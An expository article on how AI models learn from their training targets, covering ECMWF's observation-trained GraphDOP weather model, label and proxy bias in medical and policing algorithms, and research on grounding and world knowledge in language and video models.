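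### GraphDOP: a global model trained on satellite readings

ObsCast depends on a dense network of ground stations, which most of the world lacks. A global forecast has to get most of its information from satellites. ECMWF's project on this is AI-DOP (direct observation prediction), and its main research model is GraphDOP.

GraphDOP's training task resembles that of a language model. GraphDOP receives all the observations from one 12-hour period and predicts those from the next. Its loss is squared error, weighted so that the most numerous kinds of reading don't dominate. The original version trained on observations from 2004 to 2021.

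A satellite measures air temperature only indirectly, through *radiance*, the radiation that reaches it from a deep layer of the atmosphere. Radiance also depends on humidity, clouds and the surface below. In 4D-Var, people supply the formulas that connect radiance to temperature. GraphDOP has to learn the connection from examples in which balloons or ground stations measured the same air that a satellite observed. It can then apply this connection over oceans where no balloons fly.

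One network converts the readings into a shared internal description of the atmosphere, with 1,024 numbers at each of about 40,000 points around the globe. A second network moves this description forward in time, and a third converts it into a predicted reading for any instrument, place and time. Rivera observes that the system no longer produces an analysis but still has to solve the problem that the analysis solved. The model must combine scattered readings into some picture of the present, although the numbers in that picture need not correspond to temperature, wind or any other familiar quantity.

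GraphDOP isn't completely free of physics-model data. Alexe and colleagues checked some station and balloon data against ERA5 to remove extreme outliers, a step they expect to be able to avoid in future. They excluded winds estimated from cloud movement in satellite images, because assigning a height to those winds usually relies on a physics model. Lean and colleagues later included these winds.

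The most recent detailed scores appear in Boucher, Alexe and colleagues' *AI-DOP*, a newsletter article from January 2026. It compares GraphDOP with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022, using instrument readings as the reference. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's temperature forecasts near the ground began with an error of 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the IFS, and remained more accurate until about day four. Its surface wind forecasts were more accurate for all ten days.

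Higher up, GraphDOP and the IFS were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours. After that the IFS was better, particularly for large-scale pressure patterns and for winds at the height of the jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere. GraphDOP's errors were larger in winter, which Boucher and colleagues attribute to less predictable weather and a lack of training data on conditions such as snow.

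Part of the surface advantage probably comes from learning how station readings differ from the weather around them, rather than from forecasting the weather better. A raw IFS forecast gives the average over a grid cell, while a thermometer measures the temperature at one spot in it. Alexe and colleagues cite evidence that simple statistical corrections cut the IFS's errors at stations by 10% to 15%. A similar cut here would lower the 2.4-degree error to between 2.04 and 2.16 degrees, closing about half of the gap.

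The article has no scores for AIFS. Since AIFS generally beats the IFS, a model that matches the IFS may still be less accurate than the best reanalysis-trained models. GraphDOP's results show that a model can learn to forecast global weather almost entirely from readings, but not that this works better than learning from ERA5. The slides from April 2026 describe the surface scores as already competitive and the upper-air scores as more challenging, mainly in the northern winter.

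ECMWF has since changed the design. Its *From observations to forecasts* (2026), published in November, describes a prototype that runs every day on incoming data. The prototype is a version of AIFS trained only on observations, which a program first places on a regular grid. One of GraphDOP's main weaknesses was that it had only the latest 12 hours of readings, while a physics-based system carries information forward from earlier periods through its starting forecast. The prototype addresses this by taking in 30 hours of readings. It can produce a forecast within minutes of the newest readings, but it has to handle late or missing data and failed instruments.

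### What GraphDOP has learned about instruments and weather

Lean and colleagues at ECMWF tested whether GraphDOP learned separate statistics for each instrument or something the instruments have in common. They compared its predictions of the same clouds in infrared readings, visible-light images and ground-station reports of cloud cover, and found that the cloud patterns agreed. GraphDOP also predicted detailed cloud cover, as a ground station would report it, over the South Pacific, where such reports are rare. It predicted visible-light images of places that had been dark throughout the input period, so the information must have come from other instruments.

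Some satellite instruments scan from side to side, and the radiation they measure at an angle has passed through more air. This can change a reading by about 10 degrees, often more than the weather does. GraphDOP takes the viewing angle as an input for each prediction. In another test, Lean and colleagues set the angle to zero everywhere. The stripes this effect causes disappeared from the predicted image, and the pattern of warm and cold air remained.

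The network could learn to separate this effect from the weather because the angle is in the data and changes from reading to reading, while the atmosphere doesn't depend on it. An unrecorded offset is harder to separate, because comparing instruments can't reveal an offset they all share. Lean and colleagues say it is still an open question whether GraphDOP can correct instrument biases by itself or, like 4D-Var, needs separate corrections.

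One version of GraphDOP was trained only on infrared images from satellites that see one side of the Earth, to test how much it could infer about things it didn't observe. Those images don't measure surface air pressure, but the model still placed a storm south of Iceland accurately, with about the right depth, and located the jet stream. On the unobserved side of the Earth, its predictions faded into typical conditions for the season and missed deep storms in the North Pacific entirely. Its errors there were about as large as those of a forecast that always gives the long-term average.

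In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a small change in each satellite reading would alter the predicted surface pressure in Ireland on 8 November 2022, when a storm arrived there. For the one-day forecast, the influential readings lay slightly to the west, around the storm. For the two- and three-day forecasts, they lay further west, around the low-pressure systems of those days. A model that had only learned Ireland's usual November weather would not show this pattern.

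The same tools can reveal faults. Readings from two satellite channels that mix signals from the surface and the air made the forecasts slightly worse on average. GraphDOP was also a few tenths of a degree too cold over northern Canada, so a model can have a regional bias that doesn't come from a physics model.

GraphDOP treats the air, sea and ice together because many readings depend on more than one of them. *Learning Coupled Earth System Dynamics with GraphDOP* (2025) presents this as an alternative to connecting separate models by hand. In one case Alexe and colleagues examined, GraphDOP predicted ten days ahead how a rapid Arctic freeze would change satellite readings, but its forecast showed too little new ice in the Sea of Okhotsk, off eastern Russia. It couldn't predict the ice concentration itself because no instrument in its training data reported it.

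### Designs that keep some reanalysis

Several systems use raw observations but keep reanalysis somewhere in training.

| System | How it uses reanalysis | How it uses observations |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS, GraphCast | Training data; an analysis also starts each forecast | Only through the analysis |
| HealDA | Labels for its estimate of the current weather | Inputs |
| Aardvark | Early training | Later training and inputs |
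| FuXiWeather2 | Part of the training target | Inputs and part of the training target |
| GraphDOP | Removing outliers | Inputs and training target |
| ObsCast | None | Inputs and training target |

*HealDA* (2026) replaces only the data assimilation step. Its network learns to convert observations from a short period into a map of the atmosphere, using ERA5's maps for the same times as labels. An existing AI model then makes the forecast. This removes the need to run a physics model each day, but the network is still trained to reproduce any consistent error in ERA5.

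Alexe and colleagues describe how Aardvark, developed by researchers led by Anna Allen and Richard Turner, trained first on ERA5 and then on gridded observations. *From Nowcasting to Forecasting* applies the same sequence to clouds. Its model first learned from a European reanalysis how clouds develop, then trained further on satellite measurements of cloud cover. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) instead combines reanalysis and observations in one target. The stated reason is that reanalysis keeps the forecasts consistent with the physics of heat and motion, while observations correct reanalysis errors.

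Most developers keep using reanalysis for practical reasons. It provides values for every place and hour, even for quantities that instruments rarely measure directly, such as winds high above the ocean. Its values are also physically consistent, whereas readings from different instruments may conflict. The record is long too, and most models trained on it use about 40 years of data, compared with 18 for the original GraphDOP and five for the US version of ObsCast.

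How much of a reanalysis error survives depends on how a developer combines the sources. Suppose a model's loss gives a weight of $w$ to matching the analysis $a$ and $1-w$ to matching the station reading $y$:

$$L = w(f-a)^2 + (1-w)(f-y)^2.$$

The average loss is lowest at $f = w\,\mathbb{E}[a] + (1-w)\,\mathbb{E}[y]$. In the valley where the analysis is 1.6 degrees too cold and the thermometer is right on average, equal weights would leave the model 0.8 degrees too cold. Training on reanalysis first and then on readings could remove the whole error at the station, given enough training on the readings. In the valley without a station, either approach helps only if the model can learn from other places when the reanalysis is likely to be too cold.

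Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext 3* notes that forecasts inherit any biases in the analysis that a model learns from. Its model therefore adds recent satellite images to its inputs, and station readings and satellite-based rainfall estimates to its training targets. It predicted temperature and humidity at stations kept out of training with significantly lower errors than other global models. The company's *PARDIG & SatWeave* (2026) has since released several decades of rainfall and satellite data, which should make it easier for others to train on observations.

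### Weather outside the training record

A record-breaking heatwave or storm is more extreme than anything measured before at that place, so an AI model has no equally extreme example from that place to learn from, whether it is trained on observations or reanalysis. The equations in a physics model still apply at temperatures no one has recorded, although some of the model's simplified parts may be less accurate there.

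The strongest evidence concerns models trained on ERA5. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang, Sebastian Engelke and colleagues compared GraphCast and two similar models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with ECMWF's physics model. The physics model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors were larger when an event broke the old record by a wider margin. All three AI models date from 2022 or 2023, so the gap may have changed.

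This problem may be worse for observation-only models because their training records are shorter. An event with a 2% chance of happening each year at a given place has a 55% chance of appearing at least once in 40 years of data, 30% in 18 years and 10% in five. A model can partly compensate by learning from similar events elsewhere, but a short record will contain fewer of those too.

The choice of loss function also affects how smooth a forecast is. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, with winds of 40 metres per second in the town it hits and 10 in the other. Squared error is lowest on average for a forecast of 25 in both towns, which matches neither outcome and may not trigger a warning. Alexe and colleagues attribute much of the smoothing in GraphDOP's longer forecasts to this effect. They plan to train later versions to predict a range of possible outcomes.

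Their forecast of Hurricane Ian, which hit Florida in September 2022, shows a different weakness. The forecast started several days before landfall, got the general path right, and predicted that the storm would strengthen. But the predicted storm moved much too slowly, so the forecast kept it over western Florida too long and missed the large waves that later formed to the east.

ObsCast forecasts light rain better than heavy rain. It predicts each hour's rainfall as one of nine categories, the highest of which is anything above 100 millimetres. Radar estimates for the storm over the Guadalupe peaked at almost exactly that rate, so the categories could distinguish such a storm from ordinary heavy rain but not from one twice as intense.

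ECMWF's November 2026 article presents real-time AI-DOP forecasts of significant weather events. Individual cases like these can show that a model can predict a severe event, but estimating how often it misses one or gives a false alarm requires scores over many events.

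## When the model's target is a human judgement

A weather model can learn from instrument readings alone because its target is also a reading. A model that interprets X-rays also takes instrument data as input, but it has to output something the X-ray machine doesn't record, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. A person has to supply that answer, called the label, for every training image. If the labels have a systematic error, the model learns that error, however accurate the images are.

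Labels come from three main sources.

| Source of the label | Example | Where systematic error comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | A radiologist's grade for a knee X-ray | Whatever the experts' training or grading scale overlooks |
| A record of what an institution did | Medical bills, arrests | Whom the institution treats, charges or watches |
| A later physical outcome | Death within a year of a heart trace | Who gets tests and treatment in the meantime |

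Suppose each doctor misses 20% of a certain kind of fracture, and the misses are unrelated to anything in the image. Then 80% of the training images with that fracture are labeled correctly. A model that matches this frequency gives each one an 80% probability of a fracture, so a cutoff of 50% catches them all, and the model is more accurate than the doctors who labeled its data. But if every doctor was wrongly taught that a certain faint fracture line is harmless, all the labels for it are wrong, and the model makes the same mistake. A model can therefore average out errors that clinicians don't share, but not the ones they do. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* warns that training on clinicians' assessments limits a model to their present performance, which is true only of the shared errors.

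### Knee X-rays and reported pain

Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and was based on white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Stress or other factors outside the knee might explain the difference, or the grade might not reflect some cause of pain inside the knee.

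In 2021 Emma Pierson and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They used 36,369 observations of 4,172 people from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study of people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They set aside 1,295 of these people for testing. In simplified form, the loss for one knee was

$$L = (Y - \hat{Y})^2 + \lambda \sum_j (C_j - \hat{C}_j)^2,$$

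where $Y$ is the reported pain score, each $C_j$ is one of 19 features that radiologists had graded, and the hats mark the network's predictions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the radiologists' grades count. Their judgement therefore still helped to train the network, but pain was the main target and the X-ray was the only input.

On a 100-point scale, Black patients in the test group rated their pain 10.6 points worse on average than other patients did. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, and 6.1 points among patients for whom the network predicted the same pain. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's prediction for 43%.

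*A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, quotes Jure Leskovec, one of the researchers, as concluding that "the pain is, in fact, in the knee". His conclusion is stronger than the results support, since more than half of the gap remained and the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

Another possible objection is that the network recognised patients' race from the X-ray and learned that Black patients report more pain. That would shrink the gap without revealing anything about knees. But the network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups. Pierson and colleagues then retrained it without any Black patients, which gave it little chance to learn a link between race and pain. It still explained about a fifth of the gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did.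 Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. Some of that improvement could come from recognising race, but it could equally come from training on a wider range of knees.

A patient's report of pain was a better target than an expert's grade, even though people report their own exercise badly. A motion sensor can measure exercise, but only the patient feels the pain. Reported pain still has faults as a reference value. *Machine Learning and ECG‐Derived Biomarkers for Objective Pain Assessment* notes that it depends on how well patients can communicate and that the people treating them can influence it. If one group of patients habitually gives higher scores for the same pain, a network trained on those scores could learn to predict higher scores for that group.

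The choice of label could affect who gets a knee replacement. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) reports that hospitals typically require a grade of 3 or higher before replacing a knee. Pierson and colleagues describe the formal guidelines as looser but cite earlier research that found patients with higher grades were more likely to have surgery. In a simulation, they replaced the grade with the network's score while keeping the number of "severe" knees the same. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery rose from 11% to 22%. The simulation can't show whether those operations would have helped.

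In *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) have since predicted pain from X-rays in another population, using records of 17,157 patients. Their predictions were off by about 2 points on average on a scale of 0 to 10. The errors were similar across racial groups, but those groups also reported fairly similar pain, so the study provides little evidence about whether X-rays can explain a racial gap in pain.

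Other developers still train models to reproduce the grade. *Knee-xRAI* does so partly by measuring how much the joint space has narrowed. Without that measurement, the share of grade-4 knees it recognised fell from 88% to zero, which is unsurprising because narrowing largely defines the higher grades. A developer can also predict physical damage and pain separately. *OA-MAP* (2026) has one target for a loss of at least 0.7 millimetres of joint space and another for a lasting rise of at least 9 points on a 100-point pain scale.

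### Health costs in place of illness

When nobody has recorded the quantity that matters, developers often use a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that usually rises and falls with it. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients who need extra care, and many of these algorithms predict medical costs, because insurers record costs for everyone and sicker people tend to have higher costs.

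Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined an algorithm that predicted patients' costs, using the records of about 50,000 patients at a large hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing it against actual costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty in getting to a doctor, distrust and discrimination.

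The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

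Each model was best at finding what its label measured, and the differences in accuracy were modest. The share of Black patients nearly doubled. (A better-known figure from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. No retrained model produced it.)

A count of chronic conditions is also an institution's record, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients see doctors less, the count understates their illness too. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings provide a partial check. At the same risk score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function, so the measurements and the diagnoses both indicated that Black patients were sicker.

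The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a label that combined health and cost, and with that label, Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at a given score fell by 84%.

Removing race from the inputs would not have helped, because the algorithm never used it. *In medicine, how do we machine learn anything real?* (Ghassemi and Nsoesie, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a model predicted which patients would miss appointments. The model stayed biased after its developers removed personal details, because its inputs still included past missed appointments, and some of the patients who had missed them couldn't afford transport or childcare.

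Extra inputs can make a biased label do more harm. Suppose two patients both need $10,000 of care, but one has poor access to doctors and receives only $7,000 of it. A model trained to predict spending without information about access predicts $8,500 for both and correctly ranks them as equally needy. With an input that reveals access, such as a postcode, it can predict $10,000 and $7,000, which reduces its loss to zero but wrongly ranks the second patient as less needy. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) describes a test on real patients in which a model with 128 inputs found more high-need patients, and more Black patients, than one with 150.

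### Labels extracted from written reports

Training a chest X-ray model can require hundreds of thousands of labels, more than radiologists have time to write for that purpose. Developers therefore often use a program to convert the reports radiologists wrote during ordinary care into labels such as "pneumonia: yes". *RoentMod*, published in March 2026, still used such labels for 88,109 scans from a Spanish hospital.

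Labels extracted from radiology reports bring the errors of text back into a model whose inputs are all images. A radiologist checking the position of a tube may not mention an old scar, and the program extracting the labels may then record that the scar isn't there. The program can also misread what the radiologist did write. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts labels less accurately from reports in some languages than in others, so patients' labels depend on the language their doctor writes in.

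Stanley, Mehta and colleagues tested what happens when only one group's labels are wrong (*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, 2025). Their models sorted about 192,000 mammograms into dense and non-dense breast tissue. In each experiment, they chose one group of images and, of that group's patients in the second-densest of four categories, changed the label for 30% from "dense" to "not dense". The group was either a random third of all images, which a model can't recognise, or the images from one manufacturer's machines, which a model can tell apart from the rest perfectly.

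The models output a score, so someone has to choose the cutoff above which an image counts as dense. Stanley and colleagues set this cutoff to give a 10% false alarm rate on a separate set of images, once using correct labels and once using labels with the same error as the training data. The table shows how many truly dense images the models then found in the mislabeled group.

| Mislabeled group | No false labels | False labels in training only | False labels in training and when choosing the cutoff |
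|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm (3% of images) | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE (8%) | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic (89%) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

When the model couldn't recognise the mislabeled group, the false labels lowered its scores for dense images in every group, and a correctly chosen cutoff made up for it. When the group was small and recognisable, the model learned the error for that group alone, and a single cutoff couldn't fix it. The results in the last column have a different cause. If the model correctly flags a dense image labeled "not dense", the check counts this as a false alarm. The cutoff therefore has to rise, and the model misses more dense images. With Hologic, most of the data was affected, and the model missed nearly half of the dense images.

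*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) uses the term "biased ruler" for test labels that share the training data's bias. It also reports that bias grew in a model trained on partly automatic labels that were worse for some ages, even though the training data had equal numbers of patients from each age group.

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that models were more likely to call a sick patient healthy if the patient belonged to a group that has historically received worse care. This happened in three large chest X-ray datasets and a fourth that combined several sources. Biased labels may contribute to the problem. If the labels also missed disease more often in those patients, the true gap could be larger than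 the measured one.

### Race and other clues in medical images

Stanley and colleagues used manufacturers as a convenient example, but models can also recognise groups of people. They cite evidence that a model can tell patients' self-reported race from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, and that sex is harder to tell from photographs of the retina. *SHORTKIT-ML*, from April 2026, notes that a patient's demographic group can be recovered from the internal numbers a model computes for a radiology image, even when the group has no direct bearing on the diagnosis.

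If doctors miss a disease more often in Black patients, a model that can detect race can lower its loss by predicting the disease less often for those patients. Leaving race out of the patient's record wouldn't prevent this, because the information is in the image. However, a model that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it.

Images contain many other clues of this kind, which researchers call *shortcuts*. In one case that *SHORTKIT-ML* cites, the scanner's identity perfectly predicted which patients had hip fractures. In another, models detected a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors use to treat it. Such a model would do well in tests but miss patients who had not yet been treated.

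Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health showed in 2024 that shortcuts can let a model predict diet from knee X-rays, even though knees don't show what people eat. They used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, as Pierson and colleagues had, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The models were right 73% of the time for beer and 63% for beans, according to ZME Science. An X-ray may contain signs of where and when it was taken, and perhaps of the patient's age or sex, all of which could be related to diet. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year of the X-ray.

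These results call for some caution about the pain study. Pierson and colleagues checked their network with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a prediction. As *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* points out, the bean model produced heatmaps too, so a heatmap is weak evidence that a model has found something medically real. The comparisons within racial groups and the network trained without Black patients are better evidence, because a shortcut based on race would not have worked in either case.

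### Arrests in place of crimes

Police don't know about every crime, so models of crime often learn from arrests. Whether an offence leads to an arrest depends partly on whether an officer is nearby. Stanford HAI describes models that predict future arrests to help US judges decide whom to release before trial. In one major city, police concentrated on certain neighbourhoods and arrested Black residents at higher rates, although white residents were just as likely to reoffend. A model trained on those arrests would rate Black defendants as more dangerous and could keep more of them in jail.

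If police also use the predictions to plan their patrols, the error can sustain itself. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and each patrol makes the same number of arrests on average. Each district's share of arrests then equals its share of patrols. If the police start by sending 60% of patrols to the first district, the model predicts that 60% of crime will happen there. The police again send 60% of patrols, and the next year's arrests appear to confirm the prediction. More years of data would never show that the districts have the same amount of crime.

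The gap grows if the police respond more than proportionally. If they divide patrols according to the square of predicted crime, the split goes from 60:40 to 36:16, which gives the first district 69% of patrols. That share rises to 84% and then 96% in the next two rounds. The model's predictions of arrests stay accurate throughout, provided it takes the new patrols into account.

Data that don't depend on patrols can break this loop. Suppose half of all recorded crimes came from residents' calls, and people in both districts called equally often. If patrols were assigned in proportion to recorded crime, the more heavily patrolled district's share would fall from 60% to 55% and then to 52.5%, moving towards an even split. But people who distrust the police may call less, which would introduce another systematic error. In an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic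 Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue that a more accurate model wouldn't solve many of the ethical problems with predictive policing and could hide problems in how the police work.

### Deaths and other later outcomes

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity. A developer can train a model on cardiologists' interpretations of each recording, or on whether the patient had a heart attack or died within a year. Training on outcomes lets the model learn warning signs that no cardiologist knows about. It also avoids most errors of judgement, at least for deaths, since doctors rarely disagree about whether someone has died. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* recommends targets such as mortality or reported pain wherever possible.

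Outcomes take time to collect. The pain target in *OA-MAP* requires follow-up visits as late as five years after the first scan, by which time hospitals may have changed their scanners or treatments. Even a label collected years later can be a human judgement. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis*, from October 2025, predicts how a knee will look after four years, using the Kellgren–Lawrence grade at that date as its label. The model ranked a knee that got worse above one that didn't 81% of the time on the original data and 71% of the time at an outside hospital.

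Many outcomes are also missing because nobody tested for them. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with a blocked artery, so the true risk is 10% in both. Doctors test 400 people in the first group and find 80 of the blockages, but test only 100 in the second and find 40. If the data count untested people as healthy, a model will estimate the risk at 8% in the first group and 4% in the second. If the developer leaves untested people out, the estimates become 20% and 40%, which makes the second group appear to be at twice the risk of the first. Court records have a similar gap, because they can't show whether a defendant whom a judge kept in jail would have reoffended if released.

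Treatment changes the outcome that a model is trained to predict. Suppose 20% of patients with an alarming heart trace would die within a year if untreated, but doctors give all of them a drug that cuts this to 5%. Patients with a mildly abnormal trace get no drug, and 8% of them die. A model trained on these deaths would correctly predict that patients with the alarming trace are more likely to survive under present care. A hospital that used its predictions to decide who needs the drug would take it away from the patients who benefit most. Adding treatment to the model's inputs wouldn't solve this, because the data contain no untreated patients with the alarming trace. To predict how these patients would do without the drug, the model would need data that include some who didn't get it, such as data from a trial that assigned the drug at random.

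## What models learn about the world behind their data

A model can predict deaths correctly under present treatment but fail if doctors change the treatment. Such a model has learned patterns in its records without learning what produces them, and a model trained on sensor readings can do the same. GraphDOP could locate a storm from infrared images alone, so it had learned something about the atmosphere as well as its instruments. But a low prediction error doesn't show how much of the world's structure (its objects, places and forces) a model has learned. Researchers have looked for such structure in models trained on text, on video and on the paths of planets.

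### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how the symbols in a computer could mean anything except to the people who read them. His example was someone who speaks no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never connects a word to the thing it refers to.

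Harnad also proposed a solution, which *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises. A system would first learn to tell sensory inputs apart and sort them into categories. Those categories would ground a basic set of words, and the system could learn other words from combinations of these. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description. So even on Harnad's view, a system could learn most words without sensory experience of the things they refer to.

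*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's criticism applied only to symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He hoped that neural networks would supply the missing link to the senses. Language models are neural networks, but their inputs are words, so Bender and Koller made a new argument about these models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020).

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is the intent, something outside language that a speaker uses the expression to convey. A model trained only to predict text receives the expressions but never the intents. Bender and Koller argue that the expressions don't determine the intents, so no amount of text can teach a model what the words mean.

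The best-known illustration in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) is an imagined octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages well enough to pose as one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

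Bender and Koller gave a similar request to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice in such cases, which counts against their expectation that a text-trained system would fail when people raised new topics. It doesn't refute their argument about meaning, which follows largely from their definition of meaning. Many chatbots were also trained on images and human ratings, and Bender and Koller exclude such systems from their claim.

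One reply is that text contains more than expressions. Bender and Koller concede that computer code on the internet includes tests that pair a program's input with the correct output, which gives a learner partial grounding if it can recognise them. Ordinary writing has similar pairs, such as a news story that reproduces a sensor reading by giving the Guadalupe River's height at 5:10 am.

A model can also learn how things relate to each other without any link to the things themselves. If travel books put three towns 30, 40 and 50 miles apart, those distances determine the shape of the triangle the towns form, but not which way is north or which of the triangle's two mirror images is correct. More distances between the same towns wouldn't help, just as more readings from one thermometer don't show its offset. But the triangle is enough to predict how long a drive will take.

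*Symbols and grounding in large language models* notes that informed people still disagree about how much human meanings depend on the senses, and suggests looking for measurable differences between grounded and ungrounded models. In *Language writ large*, Harnad argues that language models have no sensory grounding, but suggests that constraints built into language at scale may explain some of their apparent understanding.

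### Maps and dates in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that language models encode both locations and dates in their internal numbers. They used *probes*, which are simple formulas that estimate a fact from those numbers. To probe for location, a researcher gives the model the names of many cities, records the numbers it computes for each, and fits a formula that converts them into latitude and longitude. If the formula also works for cities left out of the fitting, the numbers encode where the cities are.

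Text-trained models can recover whatever layout their sources share, even if the place is fictional or the layout was copied from one faulty atlas. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* cites a 2012 paper by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the geography of Middle-earth.

A successful probe shows only that the model encodes the information. The model may not use it, and getting the model to report it is a separate problem.

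### Words for senses and movement

If language lacks something that the senses provide, the gap should be widest for words about sensation and movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, using about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. Some ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or through actions with each part of the body.

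Four models rated the same words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. On each scale, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Kind of scale | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
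|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7 scales) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Training on images may explain part of GPT-4's lead. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement between scales, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI hasn't fully disclosed. GPT-4 also matched people on taste about as well as people matched each other, and it can't have learned flavours from images.

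Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see the study as evidence that language models can help separate what people learn through language from what they learn through their senses. But the models it tested are now old, and a later experiment suggests that more text can close much of the gap. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings. They compared which words the model and people treated as similar. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on English words that weren't in the training set. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation on English words to 0.58.

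Before this training, the model did worst on the visual scale, with a correlation of −0.08, even though GPT-4o-mini can take images as input. Image input evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will rate words as people do. The human ratings are self-reports, so the retrained model probably also learned any consistent errors in them.

### What video models learn about objects

People seldom write that a cup still exists when a box hides it, but videos often show objects disappearing from view and reappearing. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested whether Meta's V-JEPA model could learn such regularities by watching video.

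V-JEPA doesn't predict every pixel. One network, the encoder, turns video into an internal description, and another predicts the description of a hidden part from the visible part. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = \left\lVert p(f(V_{\text{visible}})) - f'(V_{\text{hidden}}) \right\rVert_1,$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $f'$ is a slowly updated copy of it, and $p$ is the predictor. The bars mean adding up the absolute differences. The encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact flutter of leaves, and keep what helps with prediction.

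The test comes from research on infants, who tend to look longer at impossible events. The two videos in each pair are identical except for one event. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but reappears in only one. The model predicts a description of the coming frames, and its error is the distance between that prediction and the description of the actual frames. The model gets a pair right if its error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

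V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel-lab. Untrained copies of the network scored close to chance, as did VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Garrido and colleagues had to ask the language models which video was impossible, so their scores are only loosely comparable with V-JEPA's. Both language models are also well behind today's.

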